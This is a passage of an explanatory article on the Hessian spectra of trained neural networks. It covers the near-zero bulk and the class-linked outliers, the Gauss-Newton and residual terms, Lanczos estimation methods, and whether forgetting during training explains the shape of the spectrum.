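# Catastrophic forgetting and the Hessian: why trained networks have so many near-zero eigenvalues, and what that says about generalisation

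## What is the Hessian, and what does it have to do with forgetting?

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to its weights. It describes how the loss curves around the current weights, or how fast the loss climbs when the weights move slightly in a given direction. In trained image classifiers, the loss is steep in a few directions and almost flat in nearly all the others. One explanation is that training keeps what many examples share and forgets what only a few need, such as what the network learned to fit a mislabelled image, and that this forgetting leaves the flat directions behind. A loss with only two weights is enough to introduce most of these ideas.

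### Loss, gradient and curvature

A network computes its output from an input, such as an image, and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels, averaged over the training set. Most image classifiers use the cross-entropy loss. Their last step, the softmax, turns the raw outputs into one probability per class, and the loss on an image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to its label.

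The gradient is the list of first derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, from the weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to searching for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball finds a local minimum, which may not be the lowest point overall. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient for each step on a small random batch of examples, which takes far less computation than using all of them.

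Now suppose that a network has just two weights, a and b, that training has brought both to zero, and that the loss around that point is

L = ½(10a² + 0.01b²).

For the loss 5a² + 0.005b², moving a by 1 from the minimum raises the loss by 5. Moving b by 1 raises it by only 0.005, so b has to move about 32 units to raise the loss by 5. The Hessian of this loss is a two-by-two matrix with 10 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector v of a Hessian H is a direction in weight space that H only rescales (Hv = λv), and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along that direction. The a axis is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10, and the b axis is one with eigenvalue 0.01.

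In a real network, each eigenvector is a combination of weights rather than a single weight. If we replace a by (a + b)/√2 and b by (a − b)/√2 in the formula above, the eigenvalues are still 10 and 0.01, but the steep direction now raises both weights together, and the flat one raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. A near-zero eigenvalue therefore means that some combination of weight changes hardly affects the loss, not that any single weight is useless.

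The spectrum is the full set of eigenvalues, as many as there are weights. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) divides it into the bulk, the large majority of eigenvalues that cluster near zero, and the outliers, the few that stand clearly apart. In the two-weight example, 0.01 stands in for the bulk and 10 for the outliers. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes this as a persistent pattern whose origin earlier work had left open. Sharpness means the largest eigenvalue, 10 in the example, and a flat minimum is one with low curvature. Changing the 0.01 to 1 would not change the sharpness, so sharpness alone gives no information about the bulk.

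### The loss near a minimum

The two-weight formula is a special case of a general one. Write w for the weights at the end of training, δ for a small displacement, g for the gradient at w and H for the Hessian there. To second order,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

At a minimum the gradient is zero and the middle term drops out. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the components of the displacement along the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the rise in loss is

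L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + …).

Each direction contributes separately to the change in loss, in proportion to its eigenvalue and to the square of the distance moved along it. For a network this is only an approximation for small displacements, so the loss can still change further out along a direction with a zero eigenvalue. Training also seldom stops at an exact minimum. Sagun and colleagues found that after long training the gradient was small but not zero. Some eigenvalues were still negative, so the loss curved downwards along those directions, but they were much smaller in magnitude than the outliers.

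A network can forget a training example with almost no change in its training loss, because that loss is an average. Suppose the two-weight network has 1,000 training images. Moving b by 1 raises the average loss by 0.005, which could mean a rise of 0.005 on every image, or a rise of 5 on one image and none on the other 999. With cross-entropy, a rise of 5 takes the probability of that image's label from 99% to below 1%. The curvature along b for that image alone is 10, the same as the curvature along a for the whole dataset, but averaging over 1,000 images reduces it to 0.01. The pull back toward the minimum is also weak. At b = 1 the gradient of the average loss along b is 0.01, while at a = 1 the gradient along a is 10.

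Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) make the same point about real networks in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Earlier work had linked memorised examples with high curvature, measured one example at a time. Merullo and colleagues argue that different memorised examples have different steep directions, so the curvature in those directions is low when averaged over the dataset, while directions that many inputs use stay steep because their curvature adds up.

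### The two parts of the Hessian

Curvature in the loss has two sources. For a network with a single output f on one example, and a loss ℓ that depends on f, differentiating twice gives

∇²ℓ = ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. Averaging over the training set gives the Hessian as a sum of two matrices.

The Gauss-Newton term, the average of ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ, contains only first derivatives of the network's output. It measures how strongly small weight changes move the outputs, scaled by how sharply the loss curves as an output moves. The usual losses are convex in the output, so ℓ″ is never negative and neither are the eigenvalues of this term. Any negative eigenvalue of the Hessian must therefore come from the residual term, the average of ℓ′ ∇²f, which measures how the output curves as the weights change, scaled by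 how much error remains. With the squared error ½(f − y)², ℓ′ is the remaining error f − y, so the residual term nearly vanishes on a training set that the network fits almost perfectly. Sagun and colleagues argued that one can also ignore it near a minimum where errors remain, provided that the errors are uncorrelated with the curvature of the outputs. That condition does not always hold, and Arjevani points to networks with a non-negligible residual term that still have many zero eigenvalues.

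A classifier has one output per class, so ∇f becomes a matrix J of first derivatives and ℓ″ becomes a small matrix with a row and a column for each class. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) gives this form in full. For softmax with cross-entropy, ℓ″ is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. With two classes and one output, it reduces to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the network gives each class 50% and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%. Examples that the network classifies with confidence therefore add little to the Gauss-Newton term.

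The Gauss-Newton term is also called the Fisher information matrix, because diag(p) − ppᵀ does not depend on the label. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's predicted probabilities. To compute it, one draws a label from the model's own predictions, takes the gradient of that label's log-probability, multiplies it by its own transpose, and averages over draws and inputs. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) proves that the result equals the Gauss-Newton term whenever the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label, as with squared error and cross-entropy. The residual term also explains the equality, since its error for class c is the predicted probability p_c, minus 1 if c is the label. If the labels came from the model's predictions, these errors would average to zero,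 leaving only the Gauss-Newton term.

Studies of classifiers therefore use "Fisher" and "Gauss-Newton" almost interchangeably, and often use either in place of the Hessian. The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal for these losses, but they only approximate the Hessian. Many programs also compute the "Fisher" using the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model, which produces a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher". *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) describes what goes wrong when people confuse the two.

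### Memorisation, generalisation and two kinds of noise

Generalisation is performance on examples not used in training. Memorisation is fitting a training example in a way that depends on that example having been in the training set. The standard case is a mislabelled image. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck", nothing in the other images supports that label, so the network can fit it only by memorising it. A correctly labelled but very unusual photograph can also require memorisation, but this is harder to establish because the network may have learned enough from other images to classify it.

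Networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data. In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) trained a network with one hidden layer on 60,000 handwritten digits five times, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels shuffled. It reached 100% training accuracy every time, but a network fitted to purely random labels does no better than chance on new examples. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned a general rule or memorised its examples.

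Chatterjee calls the shuffled labels "label noise". This is a kind of data noise, meaning wrong labels or meaningless inputs in the training set, which the network can fit only by memorising them. The literature on SGD uses "noise" to mean gradient noise, the difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient over all the data. In *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, Beneventano (2023) uses "noise covariance" for how much gradients vary from example to example, and they vary considerably even when every label is correct. Larger batches reduce gradient noise, as course slides from the University of Toronto explain, and using the whole training set at every step removes it, but neither changes the data noise. Data noise can still add to gradient noise, because a mislabelled image tends to pull the weights in a direction that few other images support.

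### Two meanings of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp drop in a network's accuracy on task A when it goes on to train only on task B. Psychologists and computer scientists described it from 1989 onwards, and researchers have since found it in image classifiers, game-playing agents and large language models. Lower accuracy need not mean that the knowledge is gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites language models that recovered a lost ability under a different prompt, or after brief training on a few old examples.

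Forgetting within a run happens while a network trains on one dataset, with no second task. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) define a forgetting event as a training example going from correctly classified to misclassified. The idea came from treating each SGD batch as a small task, because a step that helps one batch may undo something the network learned from an earlier one. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) treat forgetting within a run and forgetting between tasks as instances of one underlying process, though they concede that decades of study have produced no agreed definition. They also object to definitions based on accuracy, since a learner can lose relevant knowledge without an immediate change in accuracy.

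The explanation of the Hessian's shape is about forgetting within a training run. It may or may not apply to catastrophic forgetting, because a direction that is flat for task A may be steep for task B.

### The hypothesis

The argument linking curvature to forgetting starts from how gradients add up. Chatterjee illustrates this with two training examples. The network can fit each in two equally good ways, one shared by both examples and one specific to that example. Summing the gradients counts the shared direction twice and each specific direction once, so the step along the shared direction is twice as long. With a thousand examples the imbalance is far greater. Hanada describes what this could mean for SGD. If a few photographs of huskies have snow in the background, the network may learn the rule "snow means dog", but a batch without those photographs does not reinforce the rule, and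 with a large enough learning rate the following steps may push the weights away from it. Weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero at each training step, could have a similar effect, since a rule that helps only a few images may not lower the loss enough to offset the pull. Hanada offers this as intuition and does not test it.

The hypothesis is that features shared by many examples give large eigenvalues and are reinforced by every batch, while details needed by few examples give small eigenvalues, get little reinforcement and are likely to be forgotten. This would leave a trained network with a few outliers and a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero. It would also improve generalisation, since many of the forgotten details were accidents of the training set. Each step needs its own evidence. Shared features could produce the outliers without any forgetting in the bulk, and Sagun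 and colleagues report that many eigenvalues are close to zero at random starting weights, before the network has learned anything it could forget. The network might also never learn the rare details, which would be slow learning rather than forgetting, or it might learn and keep them in directions that look flat only because so few examples use them. If it does forget them, it may lose some that it needs for new images.

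## What do the eigenvalues of trained image classifiers look like, and how are they measured?

If training forgets whatever only a few examples need, a trained network's Hessian should have many eigenvalues near zero. Measuring how many there are, and how close to zero, is difficult because the Hessian is so large. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has 11 million rows and columns. Storing it as 32-bit numbers would take nearly 500 terabytes, and the computation needed to find all the eigenvalues of a matrix grows with the cube of its number of rows. Researchers have therefore computed exact spectra mainly for networks with thousands of weights. For larger networks, they estimate the spectrum from products of the Hessian with vectors.

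### Multiplying by a matrix without writing it out

For a direction v in weight space, the Hessian-vector product Hv gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradient, supplies the gradient g. The inner product gᵀv is a single number, and v does not depend on the weights, so differentiating that number with respect to the weights gives

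∇(gᵀv) = Hv.

In the two-weight example, g = (10a, 0.01b). With v = (1, 1), gᵀv is 10a + 0.01b. Differentiating this with respect to a and b separately gives (10, 0.01), which is Hv, without the program having to build H. The method goes back to a 1994 paper by Barak Pearlmutter. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports that one such product takes as much computation as one gradient.

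A second method uses gradients alone. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, compute the gradient at w + εv and at w − εv and divide the difference by 2ε. This suits models whose weights are spread across many processors, but it works only for a narrow range of ε. If ε is too large, the result includes curvature from further away, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference between two almost equal gradients. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, they found isolated outliers for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the outliers disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

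Every Hessian-vector product also has to use the same matrix. Random image cropping and dropout, which switches off random units during training, would change the loss from one product to the next. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, removed every source of randomness they could find and summed each product over the whole training set. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, trained without random flips and crops and replaced dropout with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using the mean and variance of the current batch.

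### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats these two steps. Any vector is a sum of components along the eigenvectors, and each multiplication scales a component by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the others. In the two-weight example, starting from (1, 1), the component along a is 1,000 times the one along b after one multiplication and a million times after two. Once v stops changing, vᵀHv gives the eigenvalue.

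Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, which can be negative. Its speed depends on the ratio between the two largest eigenvalues, so two nearly equal ones take many multiplications to separate. To get the next eigenvalue, one removes the component along the eigenvector already found and starts again. Papyan instead multiplied as many vectors as there were classes at once, and made them perpendicular to one another again after each multiplication.

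Yao and colleagues also summarise the rest of the spectrum with the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which takes little compute to estimate. If each entry of the vector v is +1 or −1 at random, vᵀHv equals the trace on average, because the terms that mix different weights cancel. But a trace of 100 could come from one eigenvalue of 100 or from 10 million eigenvalues of 0.00001, and testing the forgetting hypothesis requires distinguishing these cases.

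### Estimating the whole spectrum

Ghorbani et al. and Papyan estimated whole spectra at about the same time, both using stochastic Lanczos quadrature. This technique uses a random vector of length 1 with one entry for each of the network's n weights. The vector's squared components along the Hessian's n eigenvectors add up to 1 and average 1/n each. A histogram that counts each eigenvalue in proportion to its squared component therefore equals the true spectrum when averaged over random vectors. A single vector already gives a close estimate wherever many eigenvalues lie together, because the random differences between their squared components average out.

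The Lanczos algorithm computes an approximation to this weighted histogram:

1. Call the random vector q₁ and compute Hq₁.
2. Record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, the curvature along q₁, and subtract from Hq₁ its part along q₁.
3. Record the length β₁ of the remainder, and rescale the remainder to length 1 to get q₂.
4. Repeat with q₂, removing the parts along q₁ and q₂ to get q₃, and go on for m steps.
5. Put the α values on the diagonal of a small m-by-m matrix T, with the β values next to the diagonal on both sides, and compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T in the ordinary way.

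The eigenvalues of T, known as Ritz values, approximate the eigenvalues of H. The squared first entry of each eigenvector of T gives the share of the spectrum that the corresponding Ritz value represents.

For the two-weight loss, starting from q₁ = (1, 1)/√2 gives Hq₁ = (10, 0.01)/√2 and α₁ = 5.005. Removing the part along q₁ leaves (4.995, −4.995)/√2, so β₁ = 4.995, q₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and α₂ is again 5.005. T has 5.005 in both diagonal entries and 4.995 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 5.005 + 4.995 = 10 and 5.005 − 4.995 = 0.01, and each represents half the spectrum. Two steps give the exact answer here because the matrix has only two rows.

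With millions of weights and about a hundred steps, each Ritz value in the bulk represents a huge group of eigenvalues. The method guarantees that the m weighted points have the same averages of λ, λ², and so on up to the power 2m − 1 as the weighted histogram. The last step replaces each point with a narrow bell curve to give a smooth density, and averages over several starting vectors.

Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough to compute the exact answer, trained on 1,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Eighty steps reproduced the exact smoothed curve for a given starting vector to about 14 decimal places. They then used 90 steps on larger networks, which took about an hour on ten graphics processors for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes). For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has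 over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it took about 20 hours, roughly half the time needed to train the network.

The vectors q₁, q₂ and so on should stay perpendicular, but rounding errors make them drift, and the algorithm then produces spurious copies of eigenvalues it has already found, called ghosts. Ghorbani and colleagues prevented this by storing all 90 vectors, each with one entry per weight, and correcting each new vector against all the earlier ones. Papyan skipped the correction, kept only three vectors in memory and ran everything on one processor. Ghosts appeared, but the estimated density still matched well on synthetic matrices with known spectra.

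### What the estimates cannot resolve

These measurements can't show whether a small eigenvalue is exactly zero. Ghorbani and colleagues smoothed the spectrum with a bell curve of variance 0.00001, or a standard deviation of about 0.003, so eigenvalues of 0 and 0.001 fall into the same peak. The number of steps also limits the resolution. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about the largest one divided by m². If the largest is 100, then 90 steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 0.012.

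The resolution limit of these estimates matters for the forgetting hypothesis because it can hide directions that store a single memorised image. If one memorised image alone produces a curvature of 10 along a direction, averaging over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 reduces it to an eigenvalue of 0.0002. This is far below the limit, so the direction looks the same as one that stores nothing.

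Too few steps can also create false structure. One of Papyan's plots, for a network trained on 13 images per class, has a gap between 0.00001 and 0.0001 that seems to separate a group of zeros from a group of small positive eigenvalues. Papyan attributed the gap to too few steps, though estimates of this kind used 2,048. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) handles numerical noise by setting every eigenvalue below a small threshold to zero, so the number of zeros depends on the threshold. It checks its estimates against exact Hessians on small networks.

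Algebra can prove that some eigenvalues are exactly zero, which measurement cannot do. Sagun and colleagues pointed out that with one output, each training example adds a matrix of rank one to the Gauss-Newton term, so for a network with M weights and N examples, that term has at least M − N eigenvalues of exactly zero. With ten classes, each example can add a rank of at most nine. For a network with 28 million weights and 50,000 images, at least 98% of the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues must therefore be zero, whatever the network has learned or forgotten. The residual term has no such limit, so the full Hessian can have small non-zero eigenvalues in the same directions.

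Counting outliers is uncertain too. A Lanczos run locates a well-separated outlier precisely, but it estimates the outlier's share of the spectrum from the square of a single component of a random starting vector. With 28 million weights, that share should be one part in 28 million, and the estimate from any one run can easily be several times too small or too large. Papyan therefore found the largest eigenvalues separately, removed them from the matrix, and ran Lanczos on the remainder.

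### Exact spectra of small networks

The bulk and the outliers first became clear in networks small enough to avoid these problems. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST digits, using all 1,000 at every step. In a network with ten hidden units and 7,960 weights, most of the eigenvalues lay at or near zero after training, and wider networks had more of them there. Replacing the digits with random patterns changed the spectrum.

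They then trained networks of 18 to 434 weights on points in the plane drawn from two Gaussian clusters, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, and adding weights only added eigenvalues near zero. The same split appeared with squared error in place of cross-entropy. They retrained one network from more than 5,000 random starting points to measure how much the largest eigenvalue varies by chance. When they widened the clusters enough to overlap, the two largest eigenvalues grew well beyond that variation, though the weights stayed about the same size. They concluded that the outliers depend on the data and the bulk depends on the size of the network.

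Sagun, Bottou and LeCun also computed the Hessian at intervals during training and found that the eigenvalues gathered at zero. The forgetting hypothesis predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that each training example adds less to the Gauss-Newton term as the classifier grows more confident on it. The eigenvalues could therefore fall without the network forgetting anything.

In 2017, Sagun and colleagues tested the link between the number of outlying eigenvalues and the number of classes. They drew points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, with each cluster as a class, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units and between 4,022 and 5,510 weights. In their main plot, the number of eigenvalues above the gap equals the number of classes. Their fuller results are less consistent, because they used three cutoffs for the outliers: the largest gap between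 neighbouring eigenvalues, the largest ratio between them, and a threshold at the bend in the ranked plot. The counts below are for networks trained with SGD and ReLU activation on clusters of the standard width.

| Classes | Largest gap | Largest ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

With full-batch gradient descent the threshold worked better, giving 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49 outliers. With tanh, an older and smoother activation, they could not place a threshold, and using the largest gap instead gave two or three outliers whether there were 2 classes or 20. In the ReLU networks the number of outliers grows with the number of classes, but whether the two match exactly depends on the cutoff.

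In a separate test on 1,000 MNIST digits, widening the hidden layer from 10 to 70 units did not change the shape of the largest eigenvalues. The proportion of negative eigenvalues also stayed the same, so their number grew with the network.

Arjevani reproduced these small-network spectra in 2026 and added two corrections. The near-zero bulk remains even when the examples far outnumber the weights, where the argument about the rank of the Gauss-Newton term no longer guarantees any zero eigenvalues. There are also clusters of eigenvalues between the bulk and the outliers, and the number of these clusters does not depend on the number of classes. In a regression task, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, some clusters are close to zero but positive, so an estimate with limited resolution would merge them with the bulk.

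### Full-size classifiers on real images

Papyan tested whether the pattern held in networks thousands of times larger, mainly VGG-11, a convolutional network with 28 million weights. Papyan trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Each network trained for 200 or 350 epochs (passes through the training set), and for each dataset and network Papyan tried 100 learning rates and kept the one with the best final test error. On every dataset, VGG-11 had a large concentration of eigenvalues at zero and about as many outliers as classes. Some negative eigenvalues remained even after hundreds of epochs.

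Papyan computed the spectra of the Gauss-Newton and residual terms separately. The outliers of the full Hessian appeared at about the same positions in the Gauss-Newton term, and the residual term had none. The bulk came mostly from the residual term. Its eigenvalues were almost symmetric around zero, and their number fell off with size roughly as |λ|^(−2.7), much more slowly than in a bell curve. Papyan found that the residual term was never negligible, which contradicts the suggestion by Sagun and colleagues that one can ignore it late in training. By the end of training VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the Gauss-Newton term was negligible by comparison. Earlier in the same runs, the Gauss-Newton term grew, peaked at about the epoch when the training error began to fall more slowly, and then shrank.

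The simplest form of the forgetting hypothesis does not easily explain this finding. The number of examples that share a direction can explain small eigenvalues in the Gauss-Newton term, but it explains little about a bulk that comes mostly from the residual term.

One can also compute the Hessian on images that the network did not train on. In Papyan's measurements, the training and test spectra had the same overall shape but clearly different magnitudes. Each Hessian is an average over its own images, so the number of images does not explain the difference. The Gauss-Newton term also contributed much more to the bulk in the test Hessian than in the training Hessian. This is expected because the network is less confident on new images, so each one adds more curvature.

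Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the spectrum throughout training for a ResNet-32 with 460,000 weights and a modified VGG-11 with over 10 million on CIFAR-10, and for a ResNet-18 with over 11 million on ImageNet. At random starting weights, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum. In the ResNet-32, they had disappeared after 400 steps, less than 1% of training. For the rest of the run, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. In a network with 11 million weights, that percentage would leave at most about 1,100 eigenvalues that are not close to zero.

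Moving the weights along any one eigenvector in the bulk changes the loss very little, but moving them along all of these eigenvectors together can matter as much as moving them along those of the outliers. In a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, the eigenvalues in a small interval around zero accounted for almost half of the sum of the absolute values of all the eigenvalues.

The results for negative eigenvalues depended on the dataset. Sagun and colleagues found that after training they were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which on CIFAR-10 was 0.025 for the negative ones and 0.179 for the positive ones. On ImageNet the two sums were 0.025 and 0.036, and the sums of absolute values were nearly equal, at 0.434 and 0.449. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the earlier finding came from using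 tiny datasets, which a network can fit almost perfectly. On ImageNet the network still makes many errors on its training images, so the residual term stays large and contributes negative curvature.

### Where the training recipe changes the picture

Ghorbani and colleagues also noticed that some architectures had far more extreme outliers than others, and suspected that batch normalisation explained the difference. They tested this by adding it to networks that lacked it and removing it from networks that had it. Because normalised and unnormalised networks can have eigenvalues on very different scales, they compared the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the Kth largest, where K is the number of classes. The ratio was consistently higher without batch normalisation, in ResNet-32 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet-18 on ImageNet. With batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalues stayed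 much nearer to the bulk.

They then tested the idea by changing the normalisation. Each layer normally uses the mean and variance of the current batch. When they used those of the whole training set instead, strong outliers returned and training became much slower. The largest eigenvalue was about the same in both versions, so measuring sharpness alone would not have revealed the difference. Papyan's results don't fully agree with this, because VGG-11 there included batch normalisation and still had about as many outliers as classes. The comparison doesn't settle the cause, because the two sets of experiments differ in several other ways. For example, Ghorbani and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on slightly softened labels.

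Yao and colleagues studied the effects of batch normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They trained ResNets with 20, 32, 38 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without each feature, and tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, trace and full eigenvalue density. Removing batch normalisation made the loss surface of the 20-layer network flatter, lowering the largest eigenvalue from 150 to about 100. In the 32-layer network, it instead raised the trace from 2,000 to about 10,000. It also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 87% at 20 layers and from 92% to 54% at 38 layers, and at 56 layers they could not train the network at all. The Hessian of the 38-layer network without normalisation therefore reflects poor training as much as architecture.

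These results need not contradict those of Ghorbani and colleagues, who compared eigenvalues with one another, while Yao and colleagues compared their absolute sizes. Removing batch normalisation can lower the largest eigenvalue and still leave it further from the rest. The two groups do disagree about residual connections. Yao and colleagues found that removing them slightly raised the largest eigenvalue and the trace at every depth, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing them from a ResNet-32 pulled all the eigenvalues toward zero.

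The disagreement might come from differences in the size of the networks' weights. If batch normalisation makes a network's outputs unaffected by doubling its weights, then doubling them divides the Hessian's eigenvalues by four, because the weights must move twice as far to change the loss by the same amount. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore have very different eigenvalues, and a difference in weight size could push a comparison of absolute eigenvalues in either direction.

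Batch size has a simpler effect, at least in small networks. Sagun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST digits with batches of 10 and of 512, using the same learning rate and number of steps. Both networks had the same number of outlier eigenvalues, but the large-batch network had larger ones.

The evidence conflicts on whether lower learning rates lead to sharper minima, as earlier work had suggested. Ghorbani and colleagues computed the spectrum of a ResNet-32 just before and just after they cut its learning rate at step 40,000, and found that the large eigenvalues shrank and stayed smaller. But according to Meterez and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the largest eigenvalue typically rises during full-batch gradient descent until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, so a lower rate allows a sharper Hessian. The ResNet-32 was trained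 on batches of 128, so gradient noise may explain part of the difference.

### Language models and transformers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same methods to large language models. These are also classifiers, since they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and each token in the vocabulary is a class. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, but could run only about ten Lanczos steps before the vectors lost their perpendicularity and ghosts appeared. Granziol and Juarev then studied an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, again using ten steps. They found very large negative eigenvalues and took them as a sign that the model had not memorised the text they used, which consisted of 64-token pieces of Wikipedia passages. They called the result only indicative, since OpenAI has not published the training data. By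 the rule of thumb from Meterez and colleagues, ten steps can separate the largest eigenvalues from those about a hundred times smaller, so such a spectrum gives hardly any information about the bulk.

The amount of text also affects the estimate. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that cutting the sample from 1% of the training data to 0.1% and then to 0.01% raised the largest eigenvalue and made more of the spectrum negative. Granziol and Juarev found almost no change when they used 30 times more text for Pythia-160M, and Meterez and colleagues found almost none when they went from 10 million to 100 million tokens. These results are compatible if the spectrum stabilises once the sample is large enough.

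Granziol and Juarev also tested a common shortcut that treats each layer's Hessian as a separate block and ignores curvature between layers. The Kronecker-factored approximation, a substitute for the Hessian that takes less computation, usually relies on this shortcut. On Qwen-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers, the shortcut's error in Hessian-vector products was nearly as large as the true products, with an average relative error of 0.94. Spectra computed layer by layer can therefore differ a good deal from the spectrum of the whole network.

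Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed measurement, on a transformer with about 150 million weights that they trained on 3 billion tokens. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps and made each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones, because without this the calculation lost accuracy after about 100 steps. This let them measure the spectrum down to eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. The vectors for one run took up about 750 gigabytes across 16 graphics processors.

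With batches of 1 and 64, Meterez and colleagues found a distinct group of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary, which extends the link between outliers and classes to language models. The corresponding eigenvectors lay mostly in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into one score per token. With batches of 1,024, the group was no longer clearly separate. They attribute this to the optimiser they used, Adam, which rescales each weight's steps and can cancel such differences in curvature. Negative eigenvalues were present here too. In the version of the Hessian that accounts for Adam's rescaling, they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and considerably larger at 1,024.

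In a transformer trained without weight decay, the eigenvalues below the largest ones declined smoothly instead of forming a spike at zero. In the Gauss-Newton term, the eigenvalue at rank i was roughly proportional to 1/i, so the ten-millionth was about a hundred times smaller than the hundred-thousandth. The same decline appeared at every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling, and the spectra changed little over the second half of training. The full Hessian's eigenvalues declined more slowly. An image classifier may behave differently, but the studies of image classifiers used only about 100 steps for most of their spectra and could not have followed a decline that far down. Eigenvalues described in those studies as close to zero may differ from one another by several orders of magnitude.

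## Why are there a few large eigenvalues and so many near zero?

In trained image classifiers, the large eigenvalues, or outliers, come from the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian, and there is roughly one per class. They reflect what images of the same class have in common. Most of the near-zero eigenvalues, or bulk, come from the residual term. Several mechanisms could produce the bulk, and none of those below requires the network to have forgotten anything.

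### One large direction per class

The Gauss-Newton term is an average of gradient vectors multiplied by their own transposes. Suppose three classes (cats, dogs and trucks) have 100 images each, and each image contributes one gradient g. Each gradient is the sum of two vectors of length 1, one shared by all images of the class and one belonging to that image alone. These 303 component vectors are all perpendicular to one another. The average of g gᵀ over the 300 images then has three eigenvalues of 101/300 (about 0.34) and 297 eigenvalues of 1/300 (about 0.003), and the rest are zero.

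The shared and individual parts of each gradient are equally long. The 100 shared parts in a class add up because they point in the same direction, while the individual parts are spread over 100 directions. With 200 images per class, the three large eigenvalues would hardly change and the small ones would halve.

If we subtract the class average from each gradient first, the three large eigenvalues disappear and the 297 small ones remain. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, pointed out that the outliers come from these class averages. Earlier work had called the Gauss-Newton term a covariance of gradients, but it isn't one, because it doesn't subtract the mean.

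The example supports one half of the forgetting hypothesis, since what many images share gives large eigenvalues and what is specific to one image gives small ones. But the calculation holds for any gradients of this form, including those of a network that remembers every detail of every image, so the outliers are not evidence of forgetting.

### K outliers and a second, smaller group

A classifier with K classes contributes K gradients per image. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan writes the Gauss-Newton term as a sum over images and over every label that each image could have had:

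G = Σ w g gᵀ.

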